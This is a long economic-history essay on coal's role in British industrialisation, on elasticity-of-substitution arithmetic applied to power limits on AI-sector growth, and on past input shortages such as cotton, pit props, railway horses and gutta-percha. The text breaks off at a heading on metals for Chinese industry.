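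Causation could still run the other way if miners opened coalfields near cities that were already growing. To deal with this, Fernihough and O'Rourke predict each city's closeness to coal from its closeness to rock of the Carboniferous period, roughly 300 million years ago, when much of Europe's coal formed. The age of the rock near Manchester could not depend on the city's growth, even if the opening of nearby mines did.

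In an earlier version of their paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke estimate that coal explains around 60% of the growth in European city populations from 1750 to 1900. In their basic results, being near coal made a clear difference to a city's size in 1850 and 1900, but not up to 1800. The version published in *The Economic Journal* (Fernihough and O'Rourke 2021) also reports that cities near coalfields grew much faster after 1750, with no relationship between coal and city growth before then.

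The 60% figure may overstate coal's effect on total urban growth, because the method measures how cities grew relative to each other. If a weaver moved from a town far from coal to one beside a coalfield, the gap between the towns would widen, but Europe's urban population would stay the same. Such moves would mean that coal affected where growth happened more than how much there was. The figure could also be too low, since cities far from any coalfield benefited from coal too, by buying cheap iron and cloth from cities near one. Fernihough and O'Rourke distinguish the claim that coal determined where industry grew from the claim that it caused growth overall. They tested the first claim directly. As they say, their result is consistent with the second, but it does not establish it.

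Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2026), in *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, find that coal had an effect much earlier. Using English county populations from 1086 to 1750, they find that switching from wood to coal had raised population density in the affected counties by roughly 28% by 1750. To separate the effect of coal from other causes of growth, they use the Dissolution of the Monasteries, Henry VIII's seizure of monastic property in the 1530s, which changed how easily people could claim and profit from the coal under that land.

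This result and the finding that coal made no difference to cities before 1750 can both be true. Before 1750 coal was important in England but not in most of Europe, so an English effect could easily disappear in a European average. Much of the extra population may also have lived in villages and small towns, where people dug coal, boiled salt or made nails. If the county estimate is right, coal was easing the land limit by providing heat well before steam engines spread, as Wrigley's energy figures suggest. But an increase of 28% over two centuries is small compared with what happened in the nineteenth century.

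### Britain without coal

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that coal was useful but not essential. He thinks that ingenuity caused the Industrial Revolution, and that if Britain had lacked coal, inventors would have worked on ways to do without it. Water, wind, peat and wood could have supplied more energy. Engineers would have made furnaces and engines more efficient, and the economy would have produced fewer goods that needed a lot of fuel.

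Two of Mokyr's examples, the Netherlands and Ireland, had little coal of their own. The Netherlands industrialised later than Belgium, which had coal, but the Dutch could import coal by sea and also had peat and wind. Coal cost 100% to 150% more in Ireland than in Britain, but Mokyr calculates that this raised the costs of most Irish industries by no more than 10%, which Ireland's lower wages should have offset. These examples are good evidence that a country did not need its own mines, but not that Europe as a whole could have managed without coal, since both countries could buy it from Britain.

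Clark and Jacks separate these cases in their draft. If Britain had imported all its coal from somewhere as far away as Newcastle is from London, the extra transport would have cost about 3.9% of English GDP. The iron industry might have grown much less, but the cotton industry spent little on fuel and would have carried on. This is a serious objection to the view that Britain industrialised first because of the coal under its soil, but not to Wrigley's claim that growth needed coal from somewhere.

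Clark and Jacks consider a Europe with no coal at all, in which Britain burns wood from the forests around the Baltic Sea. English households burned about 22 million tons of coal a year in the 1860s. English woodland could not have replaced that, but Clark and Jacks estimate in the draft that forests in the Baltic region and eastern Canada could have, at roughly twice the cost. The extra expense would have been at most about 2% of GDP. Industry burned the other 65% of the coal, and if it had kept using as much energy, the loss would have grown by at least another 4% of GDP. Clark and Jacks think Britain would more likely have imported iron from the Baltic than made it.

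The published article gives a lower total, according to Fernihough and O'Rourke, putting the cost of replacing coal with Baltic timber at no more than 4% of GDP as late as the 1860s. It argues that timber supplies would have been strained by then, but that the cotton industry would have been well established before energy became a serious problem.

Britain could realistically have imported iron from countries with more wood, since its ironmasters already struggled to compete with Swedish and Russian iron in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. It is more doubtful that imported wood could have replaced all the coal. The draft compares the forests' output only with what households burned, about a third of the total, and Clark and Jacks concede that heavier demand would probably have raised the cost of Baltic wood. They describe the result for industry as "no more than an interesting suggestion".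 Imported wood would also have been a case of ghost acres, and the land limit would have returned as the exporting countries industrialised and needed their forests themselves.

Richard Jones objects to the choice of date. By the 1860s England was a rich country with large fleets and plenty of capital, and he argues that it had become rich partly by burning coal for two centuries. An England that never had coal might not have been able to afford the wood. He also replies to Mokyr that the inventors of new ways to make bricks, glass and beer were ingenious, but could not have put their ingenuity to use without cheap fuel.

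The history of mechanical power partly supports both sides. The table uses figures for installed horsepower in Britain that Fernihough and O'Rourke take from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Other sources (horsepower) | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 135,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 185,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 240,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 183,000 | 98% |

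Sources other than steam, mainly water, still supplied more than half of Britain's power in 1830, when the cotton industry was already large, so Mokyr is probably right that industrialisation could have begun without steam. Continuing without it would have been much harder. Power from other sources grew by less than 80% between 1800 and 1870, while steam power grew nearly sixtyfold. Mill owners would have built more waterwheels without steam, but rivers probably could not have supplied anything close to two million extra horsepower.

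The central disagreement is over how much inventors could have achieved without coal. The Baltic calculation leaves this out because it assumes that technology would have developed the same way with fuel at twice the price. Stern, Pezzey and Lu (2020), in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, criticise Clark and Jacks for this assumption. Their own model has one sector that uses wood, whose quantity is fixed, and another that uses coal, whose price is fixed. Inventors work on whichever sector they expect to earn more from. As the population grows, wood becomes scarcer relative to coal, and inventors turn to machines that burn coal. Better machines make coal more useful, which attracts further invention.

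Earlier models of the switch to coal usually assumed that coal-using technology improved faster or more cheaply. Stern and colleagues do not assume this, and their model still produces an industrial revolution when they fit it to British data from 1560 to 1900. In one simulation, an economy with abundant wood and slow population growth never switches to coal, and its economic growth stays low. They therefore agree with Mokyr that scarcity affects what people invent, but in their model it leads inventors to work on the energy source that can expand. The result depends on customers readily switching from goods made with wood to goods made with coal, an assumption Stern and colleagues base on evidence from Sweden.

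Otojanov, in *Energy Transitions, Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, uses a similar model and estimates that without cheap coal, Britain's income per head in 1849 would have been 53% of its actual level. Giving the model economy 1% of Britain's coal reserves reduces growth in output per head from 0.33% a year to 0.12%, which compounds over three centuries to a loss of nearly half of income. Importing wood from the Baltic does not prevent this loss, because wood stays expensive.

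The estimates of 4% and 47% for what Britain would have lost without coal differ mostly because they treat invention differently. Clark and Jacks in effect assume that expensive fuel would not have slowed invention, so their 4% estimate is probably too low, particularly if an input's small share of costs understates how much the economy depends on it. Otojanov assumes that machines need a minimum amount of energy and that long-run growth depends on fossil fuel, and leaves out water and wind. These choices rule out much of what Mokyr thinks inventors would have done, so 47% is probably too high.

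## When a slow-growing input limits output and when it only raises costs

Forecasts for the AI sector, like the estimates for a Britain without coal, depend on how well people can manage with less of a scarce input. If firms can find ways to use less electricity per unit of output, a shortage of electricity mainly makes AI more expensive. Otherwise, AI can grow only as fast as the electricity supply.

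The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how easily users can switch between two inputs. It is the percentage by which they change the ratio of the inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. Suppose electricity becomes 10% more expensive relative to chips. If σ is 0.5, data-centre operators use about 5% less electricity per chip, so they spend about 5% more on electricity for every dollar they spend on chips. If σ is 1, they use about 10% less and the split of their spending stays the same. If σ is 2, they use about 20% less, and electricity's share of costs falls. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

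Operators can save some power by running more chips at lower speeds, which takes less energy per operation, by paying for better cooling, or by scrapping old chips sooner. But no chip runs without power, so σ is unlikely to be high.

### Three long-run cases

Suppose the AI sector produces its output Y with chips C, which multiply quickly, and electric power P, which grows slowly. The standard formula with a constant σ is

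Y = [a × C^((σ−1)/σ) + b × P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a and b are positive weights that add up to 1. If σ is exactly 1, the last exponent would require dividing by zero, so economists use the form that the formula approaches, Y = C^a × P^b. Bouscasse and colleagues used that form for land and labour in England.

If firms pay each input what it adds to output, output grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares. Suppose chips make up 95% of costs and grow at 0.53 a year, while power makes up 5% and grows at 0.03. (These are continuous rates, so 0.53 a year means 1.7 times as many chips after a year.) Output then grows at 0.95 × 0.53 + 0.05 × 0.03, or about 0.505 a year. Later growth depends on whether power's share of costs rises or falls.

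If σ is below 1, power's share rises. The exponent on C is negative, so the chip term shrinks towards zero as chips multiply, and Y approaches a constant multiple of P. Growth falls towards 0.03 a year, the growth rate of power. If the supply of power were fixed, the sector's output would have a permanent ceiling.

If σ equals 1, power's share stays at 5% and output keeps growing at 0.505 a year. A slow-growing input then lowers output growth somewhat, but never to the input's own rate, and even a fixed input cannot cap output. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) applies this case to an economy where computers do the cognitive work and people do the physical work. If each has half the weight, computing grows at 0.2 a year, and human labour stays fixed in both quantity and productivity, then Bara's formula gives growth of 0.1 a year indefinitely.

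If σ is above 1, power's share shrinks towards zero and growth rises to 0.53 a year. The sector could then in principle produce its output with chips alone, so this case is implausible for electricity as a whole. It is much more plausible for one source of electricity, such as gas, if the sector can buy solar power instead.

### How quickly costs shift to the slow input

A σ below 1 says where growth ends up but not how soon. In the formula, each input's cost share is proportional to its term inside the brackets. The ratio of power's share to chips' share is therefore

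(b/a) × (C/P)^((1−σ)/σ)

and it grows at (1−σ)/σ times the gap between the two growth rates. In the example the gap is 0.5 a year. The ratio starts at 5/95, or 1/19, and has to grow 19-fold before power makes up half of costs. That takes ln 19, or 2.94, divided by the ratio's growth rate. If σ is 0.5, the ratio grows at 0.5 a year and the answer is 5.9 years.

The last column of the table gives the largest factor by which output per unit of power could rise if chips became unlimited. For a starting share s, this factor is (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)).

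| σ | Years until power is half of costs | Years until power is 90% of costs | Largest possible rise in output per unit of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 20-fold |
| 0.8 | 23.6 | 41.1 | 160,000-fold |
| 1 | never | never | unlimited |

The sector's growth rate has fallen to 0.28 a year by the time power is half of costs, and to 0.08 by the time it is 90%. All three values of σ below 1 lead to the same long-run growth rate, but to very different sector sizes. The shortage matters almost at once if σ is 0.25, but if σ is 0.8, the sector could transform the economy long before it slowed down, and something else would probably have changed by then.

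The calculation also assumes that the supply of power keeps growing at 0.03 a year whatever its price. The price of power relative to chips grows at the gap divided by σ, so with a σ of 0.5 it rises about 360-fold in those 5.9 years. Part of that increase would come from chips getting cheaper, but investors would surely respond to the rest by building power plants. The table therefore shows what happens if suppliers can't respond, either because they need more time or because the input is fixed.

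### Saving power and improving algorithms

Engineers can ease a power shortage by making chips perform more operations per joule. If operations per joule grow at 0.3 a year, the effect is the same as power growing at 0.33 a year instead of 0.03. The gap in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, power then takes 14.7 years to reach half of costs, and long-run growth is 0.33 a year.

The gap between growth in chips and growth in power narrows only if designers use the improvement to make chips that draw less power. They may instead fit twice as many operations into a chip that draws as much power as before. The sector then gets twice as much computing from each chip and each unit of power, but its supply of chips still outgrows its supply of power by the same margin.

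Better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations, so in the formula they multiply the whole of Y. If algorithms improve at 0.5 a year, output grows at 0.5 a year even with no additional chips or power, and this part of growth does not depend on σ.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need roughly a sixth as much computing as the year before to train a model of a given ability. The paper puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, which allows it to compare models that never took the same test. Sixfold a year is a continuous rate of 1.8 a year, more than three times the growth rate of chips in the example.

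Anthropic's chief science officer supports this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who similarly attributes a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing.

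The estimate does not show that the sector's output could grow sixfold a year on a frozen supply of power, because it covers only the cost of training a model to a given score, and much of the sector's electricity goes into running models for customers. A higher score also may not bring in proportionally more revenue. Researchers need computing to test new algorithms, which is presumably why Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If the supply of chips and power stopped growing, algorithms would probably keep improving, but more slowly.

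### Why a small cost share can mislead

Electricity is still a small part of AI costs, so a small shortage would have little effect. Hulten's theorem implies that, in an efficient economy, losing 1% of an input that accounts for 1% of costs lowers output by about 0.01%. A large shortage can lower output by much more than this rule suggests, because the input's share of costs rises as it becomes scarcer. The table applies the formula above to an input that starts at 1% of costs.

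| σ | Output lost if supply falls by 20% | Output lost if supply falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |

In the row for a σ of 0.1, a 20% cut in the input lowers output by less than 1%, but a 50% cut lowers it by 18%. The effect of a small shortage is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

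In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), Baqaee and Farhi work out how output responds to large shocks when industries buy from each other. The response depends on elasticities of substitution, how easily workers and capital can move between industries, and who supplies whom, as well as on cost shares. Allowing for these effects almost triples their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output. The same effects make a sudden abundance of an input less valuable than its cost share suggests.

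A small cost share may even reflect past success in making an essential input plentiful. Cost shares also measure only what buyers pay for an input today. They leave out the inventions that became worthwhile because the input was cheap, so coal's small share of British output is weak evidence that coal mattered little.

### Short-run and long-run elasticities

A factory owner can do little about a higher fuel price this month, but can buy a different furnace within a few years. Estimates of σ for energy therefore depend on how long people have to adjust.

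*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) uses US data from after the Second World War to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between fossil energy and the combination of capital and labour. From one year to the next, σ is only about 0.02. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, firms went on using almost as much energy per unit of output, so energy's share of costs rose nearly in line with its price. Over the following years energy-saving technology improved much faster and the share came down again, so invention made substitution considerable in the long run.

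In their data, progress in saving capital and labour tended to be slow when progress in saving energy was fast. A likely reason is that engineers who are redesigning an engine to burn less fuel are not redesigning it to do something else. An AI sector short of power might face the same tradeoff, with chip designers working on efficiency when they would otherwise have worked on speed.

Stern and Kander (2012), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, fit a similar formula to two centuries of Swedish data and find a σ of about 0.65, far above the yearly estimate for the United States but still below 1. Energy therefore strongly limited Swedish growth while it was scarce and mattered much less once it was plentiful. More energy was a major source of growth until about 1950. After that, the main source was technology that made workers more productive.

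This is consistent with the Swedish evidence that people switched readily from goods made with wood to goods made with coal. Wood and coal are both sources of heat, whereas Stern and Kander measure how well capital and labour can replace energy of any kind.

In the earlier example, power would go from 5% to half of costs in about six weeks with a σ of 0.02, and in about 11 years with a σ of 0.65. The lower σ is useful only for a sudden shortage, since a firm that could see its power bill overtaking its chip bill would change what it bought. If σ starts close to zero and rises as firms replace their equipment, a shortage produces something like a delay, in which growth stalls while old machines are in use and picks up as new ones arrive. With a long-run σ below 1, growth would still slow down eventually.

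Neither study covers chips and electricity. Firms replace chips far more often than furnaces or power stations, which should shorten the period of low σ. But chip designers have been trying to save power for years, so the easy savings may be gone.

### German industry without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 was an unusually clean test of short-run substitution. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, German economists and business leaders argued about what would happen if deliveries stopped, and some predicted economic collapse. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) used the methods Baqaee had developed with Farhi to estimate that a stop would reduce GDP by between 0.5% and 3%.

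Russia cut deliveries over the summer and stopped its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany then bought more gas from other countries and cut its own consumption by about 20%. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals lost a lot of output, but industrial production as a whole fell only slightly, and the country had a mild recession.

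These figures are consistent with gas being hard to replace. A 26% cut with steady output would imply a σ of about 0.27 if the price that industry paid had tripled, and about 0.17 if it had risen sixfold. Output held up despite a low σ because gas was a small part of total costs and the cut was moderate, as in the 20% column of the table above. Trade also helped. A chemical firm that couldn't afford to make ammonia from gas could import it instead, so the country could cut its gas use proportionally more than any single factory could.

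The adjustment was partly luck, because the winter was mild. Some of what looked like substitution was a loss to Germany, because plants closed and jobs disappeared. The shock also happened only once, whereas an AI sector that doubles every year would need a similar saving again and again, and buyers make the cheapest savings first. The German case is therefore good evidence that a sudden energy shortage need not stop an economy, but weaker evidence about a shortage that keeps getting worse.

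### Weak links

Most economists who study AI and growth treat human labour, not electricity, as the slow-growing input. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model production as a set of tasks that complement each other. Machines take over more tasks, but growth can remain modest because output still depends on essential tasks that improve slowly. Growth might explode only if AI automated all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

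Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks weak links and estimate how much they matter. They assume a σ of 0.3 between tasks and use the formula in the last column of the first table to calculate the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour, which they count as a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth.

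The result is sensitive to σ. The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that a more recent article by Charles Jones, one of the pair, estimates a 19% gain in GDP from replacing all cognitive labour. Jones now counts that labour as half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives a gain of 19% for a σ of 0.2, 35% for 0.3 and 100% for 0.5.

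Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 mainly on estimates for capital and labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that these estimates overstate σ between tasks, because firms also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in US private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power became vastly more abundant. A falling share for a fast-growing input indicates a σ below 1, but this share fell slowly. If computing power grew at 0.3 a year more than other inputs, the share formula implies a σ of about 0.95. With a σ of 0.3, the share would have almost vanished within a decade unless firms kept finding new tasks for computers. Firms did keep finding them, so Jones and Tonetti can reconcile a low σ with the slow decline. But this also means that a σ of 0.3 understates how well the whole economy absorbs a fast-growing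 input.

The calculation also assumes that people stay in their current jobs. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers what happens if they can move. If machines do 90% of tasks at no cost and σ is 0.5, output rises 10-fold when the remaining tasks get no extra workers, but 100-fold when everyone moves to them. On the same reasoning, free cognitive labour in Jones and Tonetti's example would raise GDP by nearly 80%. An accountant may not become a good electrician, so the true gain probably lies between the figures with and without reallocation. Reallocation helps less when the slow-growing input is electricity, because nobody can turn spare chips into power.

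Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which speed up automation. The table gives the results of their March 2026 version.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines improve as in US private business since 1950 | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075; income per head in 2060 is 13% above its old trend |
| Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry | Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040; income becomes infinite before 2060 |
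| As above, but people must always do some essential tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

Infinite income is a sign that the model has left something out, and the model contains neither land nor electricity. The projections are also provisional. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk in May, Charles Jones (2026) presents a revised fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines performed in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people in US private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

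### Replies to the weak-links argument

Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once human labour is no longer the weak link, inputs such as energy would be, as Bayesian Investor also expects. This view is therefore only partly right that σ would then stop mattering, because σ between energy and everything else would matter just as much as σ between tasks did before.

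In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas firms would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. The American response to the oil shocks supports this objection, as does the model by Stern, Pezzey and Lu, in which inventors turned to coal. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI instead of with the human population, but acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

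Erdil and Besiroglu argue that weak links would keep growth slow at first even if it later explodes. When tasks are complements, automating the last few removes the last bottlenecks, so a steady pace of automation produces little growth early on and a great deal at the end. Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), makes a related point. If machines learn from experience across tasks, as a worker does, automating the second half of a job should raise productivity much more than automating the first half. The modest effects of AI on output so far are therefore only weak evidence against a later acceleration, but they aren't evidence for one.

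Erdil and Besiroglu concede that some resource, such as land or energy, must eventually stop growth, and ask whether it would do so soon enough to prevent growth of 30% a year. They estimate that energy use could expand roughly a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could expand almost a hundredfold. Even if output needed as much land per unit as it does now, a hundredfold expansion would allow about 17 years of growth at 30%. They think such inputs are unlikely to block explosive growth but do not rule it out. However, they estimate how much of each resource exists, while the arithmetic of σ depends on how fast people can bring it into use.

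## Earlier fast-growing sectors that depended on older ones

Earlier booms give some evidence of how fast suppliers respond when a growing industry needs far more than they have ever produced. British cotton mills bought fibre from overseas farms, and British coal mines bought timber. Railways needed horses, telegraph companies needed latex from a wild tree, and Chinese builders and factories needed copper and iron ore.

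### Cotton for British mills

Britain imported 5.2 million pounds of raw cotton in 1781 and 1,226 million in 1859, according to the official figures in Mann's *The Cotton Trade of Great Britain* (1860). That is an increase of about 7% a year in a crop that British farmers could not grow. Yet the price American exporters received fell from 33.8 cents a pound in 1818, when prices were unusually high, to 8.5 cents in 1840, when they were shipping eight times as much.

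In the early 1790s European spinners got most of their cotton from the West Indies. Brazil supplied 40% of Liverpool's cotton imports between 1791 and 1801, according to *The Rise of the Brazilian Cotton Trade in Britain* (2018). Then the saw gin, a 1793 machine that pulls the fibres from the seeds, made American cotton much cheaper to clean. Watkins, in *The Future Demand for American Cotton* (1901), describes planters felling forests in Alabama, Mississippi, Arkansas and Texas to open new plantations. The United States had recently taken much of this land from Native American nations. Cotton from fields like these accounted for most of the ghost acres that Pomeranz attributed to Britain.

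Enslaved people did most of the work of growing US cotton. Censuses counted about 0.7 million enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860, an increase of 2.5% a year. Cotton exports grew much faster, partly because slave owners switched from tobacco and other crops and forced enslaved people to move west. Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, argues that industry needed cheap cotton, but that cotton could have been cheap without slavery. In this account, slavery even restricted the cotton supply, because the South stopped importing enslaved Africans after 1807 without attracting free migrants, and slave owners neglected transport, which left a lot of good cotton land out of reach.

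Wright's best evidence comes from after emancipation, when white farmers in the Piedmont, the hill country east of the Appalachians, took up cotton. By the 1880s the price in Liverpool was back at its pre-war level. But that recovery took some fifteen years and relied on railways that did not exist in 1800, so it is weaker evidence that free farmers would have expanded production as fast in the early decades.

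The American Civil War (1861–1865) suddenly cut Britain's cotton supply. In 1860, the United States had provided 77% of Britain's cotton and India 17%, according to *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014). The table gives Watkins's figures for the cotton entering world trade, in thousands of 500-pound bales. The American figure for 1865 covers only cotton that reached Europe, so the table somewhat exaggerates the fall.

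| Source | 1860 | 1865 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,849 | 522 |
| East Indies | 442 | 1,053 |
| Egypt | 108 | 439 |
| Other countries | 73 | 378 |
| Total | 4,472 | 2,392 |

Growers outside the United States tripled their sales in five years but replaced only a third to a half of the missing cotton. The price in Liverpool roughly quadrupled. Before the war, people in England and India commonly believed that India grew five or six million bales a year, and some put the crop at ten million. Even at wartime prices, Europe's imports from India never rose more than 45% above their 1861 level. The statistician Thomas Ellison concluded that the crop had never reached even half the lowest of these estimates.

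British mills cut their output by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or went on short time. Indian cotton was a poor replacement because it was dirty and short-fibred, and its small seeds clung tightly to the plant. Hanlon counts patents for the three kinds of machine most important for cleaning it. Their share of patents for preparing and spinning fibre was 4% to 6% before the war, rose above 15% during it, and was back at 6% by 1867. One manufacturer took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines, which comb the fibres and remove dirt. Between 1862 and 1868, the waste from using Indian cotton fell by 19% to 30%.

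Prices confirm that the new machines mattered. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected, since it was in better supply. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, although it was still much more plentiful than before. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors did little to adapt machines to them, and their relative prices stayed low. This is more direct evidence that shortages redirect invention than the models of Britain's switch to coal provide.

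The war delayed the industry's growth, and production recovered almost as soon as it ended, but British mills did not regain their old pace. Their cotton use had increased fourfold in the thirty years before 1860, but it rose only 37% between 1860 and 1880. Over the same two decades, use rose 72% in continental European mills and 110% in American mills. All of them could buy on the same world market, so expensive cotton cannot explain why Britain fell behind.

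### Timber for coal mines

Coal replaced firewood as a fuel, but coal mines needed wooden props to hold up their tunnel roofs. In *Bois et charbon*, Fressoz estimates that British mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of props a year in the early twentieth century. A century and a half earlier, the English burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood a year. Growing timber takes about four times as much land as growing the same volume of firewood. Fressoz therefore finds it misleading to say that Britain left the organic economy.

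The energy figures still support Wrigley. British miners used one to two cubic metres of props for every 100 tons of coal. By Wrigley's conversion from wood to coal, burning those props would have replaced less than half a ton of coal. Even allowing for the extra land that timber needs, an acre of forest used for pit props made at least fifty times as much energy available as it could have supplied as firewood.

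British coal output rose from about 220 million tons in 1901 to 287 million in 1913, or 2.3% a year. Imports of pit props grew faster, at about 5% a year, from 1.88 million loads (of about 50 cubic feet each) in 1901 (Hansard, 1902) to 3.45 million in 1913. *Not Only Subterranean Forests* (Iriarte-Goñi and Ayuda, 2011) finds that Britain's use of wood of all kinds grew faster than its GDP between 1850 and 1938. Nearly all the extra wood came from abroad, and its price fell in the long run.

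Foresters on both sides of the Atlantic had expected a timber famine, but it never came. Fressoz explains that railways and steamships brought distant forests within reach, and that creosote, made from coal, let railway sleepers last for decades instead of a few years. About half of the pit props that Britain imported for its coal mines came from the Landes, a huge pine plantation in south-west France. Ships unloaded coal at Bordeaux and sailed home from Bayonne with props.

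The First World War disrupted this trade. The figures in Hansard's *Pit props and pit wood imports* imply that the average price rose from £1.29 a load in 1913 to £4.19 in 1918, while imports fell by 80%. French props cost about three times as much as before the war, and Swedish props about ten times as much. The likely causes were submarine attacks and a shortage of ships, since France and Sweden still had trees.

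Mines halved their use of props, but coal output fell by only about a fifth, and part of that fall was due to miners joining the army. Since imports of props fell further than use, home-grown timber must have filled much of the gap. Mine owners could also afford to pay more, because imported props had cost only about 3% of the coal's value in 1913. The shortage mainly raised costs, though it may also have reduced output somewhat.

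By 1925 the average price had fallen to £1.82, which meant it had risen less since 1913 than the general cost of living. Mines had begun to install steel supports, but Fressoz finds that their use of wood stayed roughly proportional to coal output until the late 1940s. Wooden props were cheaper, and they creaked before they broke, which warned the miners. Steel arches, rock bolts and hydraulic supports replaced most of them only after 1950.

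### Horses for the railways

Railways quickly ruined long-distance coaching. Twenty-nine coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and three years later only one was left. But trains could not deliver goods to a shop door, and the historian F. M. L. Thompson thought that railways without carts and carriages would have been like "stranded whales". *A horse-drawn society?* (2008) reports that the number of horses pulling freight on British roads rose from 161,000 in 1851 to 832,000 in 1911. Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2008) likewise dates the peak of horse transport in Britain to the early twentieth century.

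The number of freight horses grew by 2.8% a year. Railway freight grew a little faster, at about 3.5% a year, from roughly 90 million tons in 1860 to more than 500 million in 1911. Breeders could not meet higher demand at once, since a horse cannot do heavy work until it is about four years old. The London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872, a rise of 23%. Many prices rose in those boom years, so scarcity probably explains only part of the increase.

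This raised costs without slowing growth. It also kept a coal-powered industry dependent on farmland. By 1901, nearly 1.2 million horses worked in commercial freight and passenger transport. If each ate the oats and hay from four acres, together they needed an area equal to about 15% of England, although some of the fodder came from abroad.

Motor vehicles and electric trams eventually ended the dependence on horses. The railways' own stock of horses fell from 27,826 in 1913 to 9,077 in 1945, according to *The Fall of the Railway Horse* (2016), and the last one retired in 1967. Hauliers would have wanted lorries even if horses had stayed cheap, because lorries were faster and could travel further in a day.

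### Gutta-percha for submarine cables

Gutta-percha, a latex from South-East Asian trees, softens when heated, hardens as it cools, and keeps seawater away from a copper wire. Tarred hemp and rubber, as Victorian engineers used them, did not insulate well enough, according to Quartz's *The story of the humble latex*. Engineers laid a telegraph cable across the English Channel in 1850, and by 1900 the world had roughly 200,000 nautical miles of undersea cable. Sanzo (2023) notes in *Around the Wire* that almost all of Britain's share still relied on gutta-percha, which was by then increasingly scarce.

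Collectors usually felled the tree to get the latex. A tree might yield only about 300 grams, so a ton could take more than 3,000 trees, and replacements took decades to grow. Tully (2009) argues in *A Victorian Ecological Disaster* that this wasteful harvest nearly exhausted the wild trees. Supply kept up with demand for a while because collectors could move on to untouched forest, but they were depleting a stock, as coal miners do, and theirs was much smaller.

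The price of gutta-percha is hard to trace because merchants sold it in many grades and often adulterated it, but the better grades became scarce and expensive. Plantations in Java eased the shortage somewhat, as workers there extracted the latex from leaves and left the tree standing. Demand also grew more slowly once companies had laid the main routes, since a good cable lasted for decades. By the 1950s, polyethylene, a synthetic plastic, had largely replaced gutta-percha.

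Here too, the shortage raised costs, but the cable companies paid more and kept building. This case came closer than the others to a hard limit on supply. If the companies had needed several times as much gutta-percha before the plantations matured, they would probably have had to wait for trees to grow.

### Metals for Chinese industry

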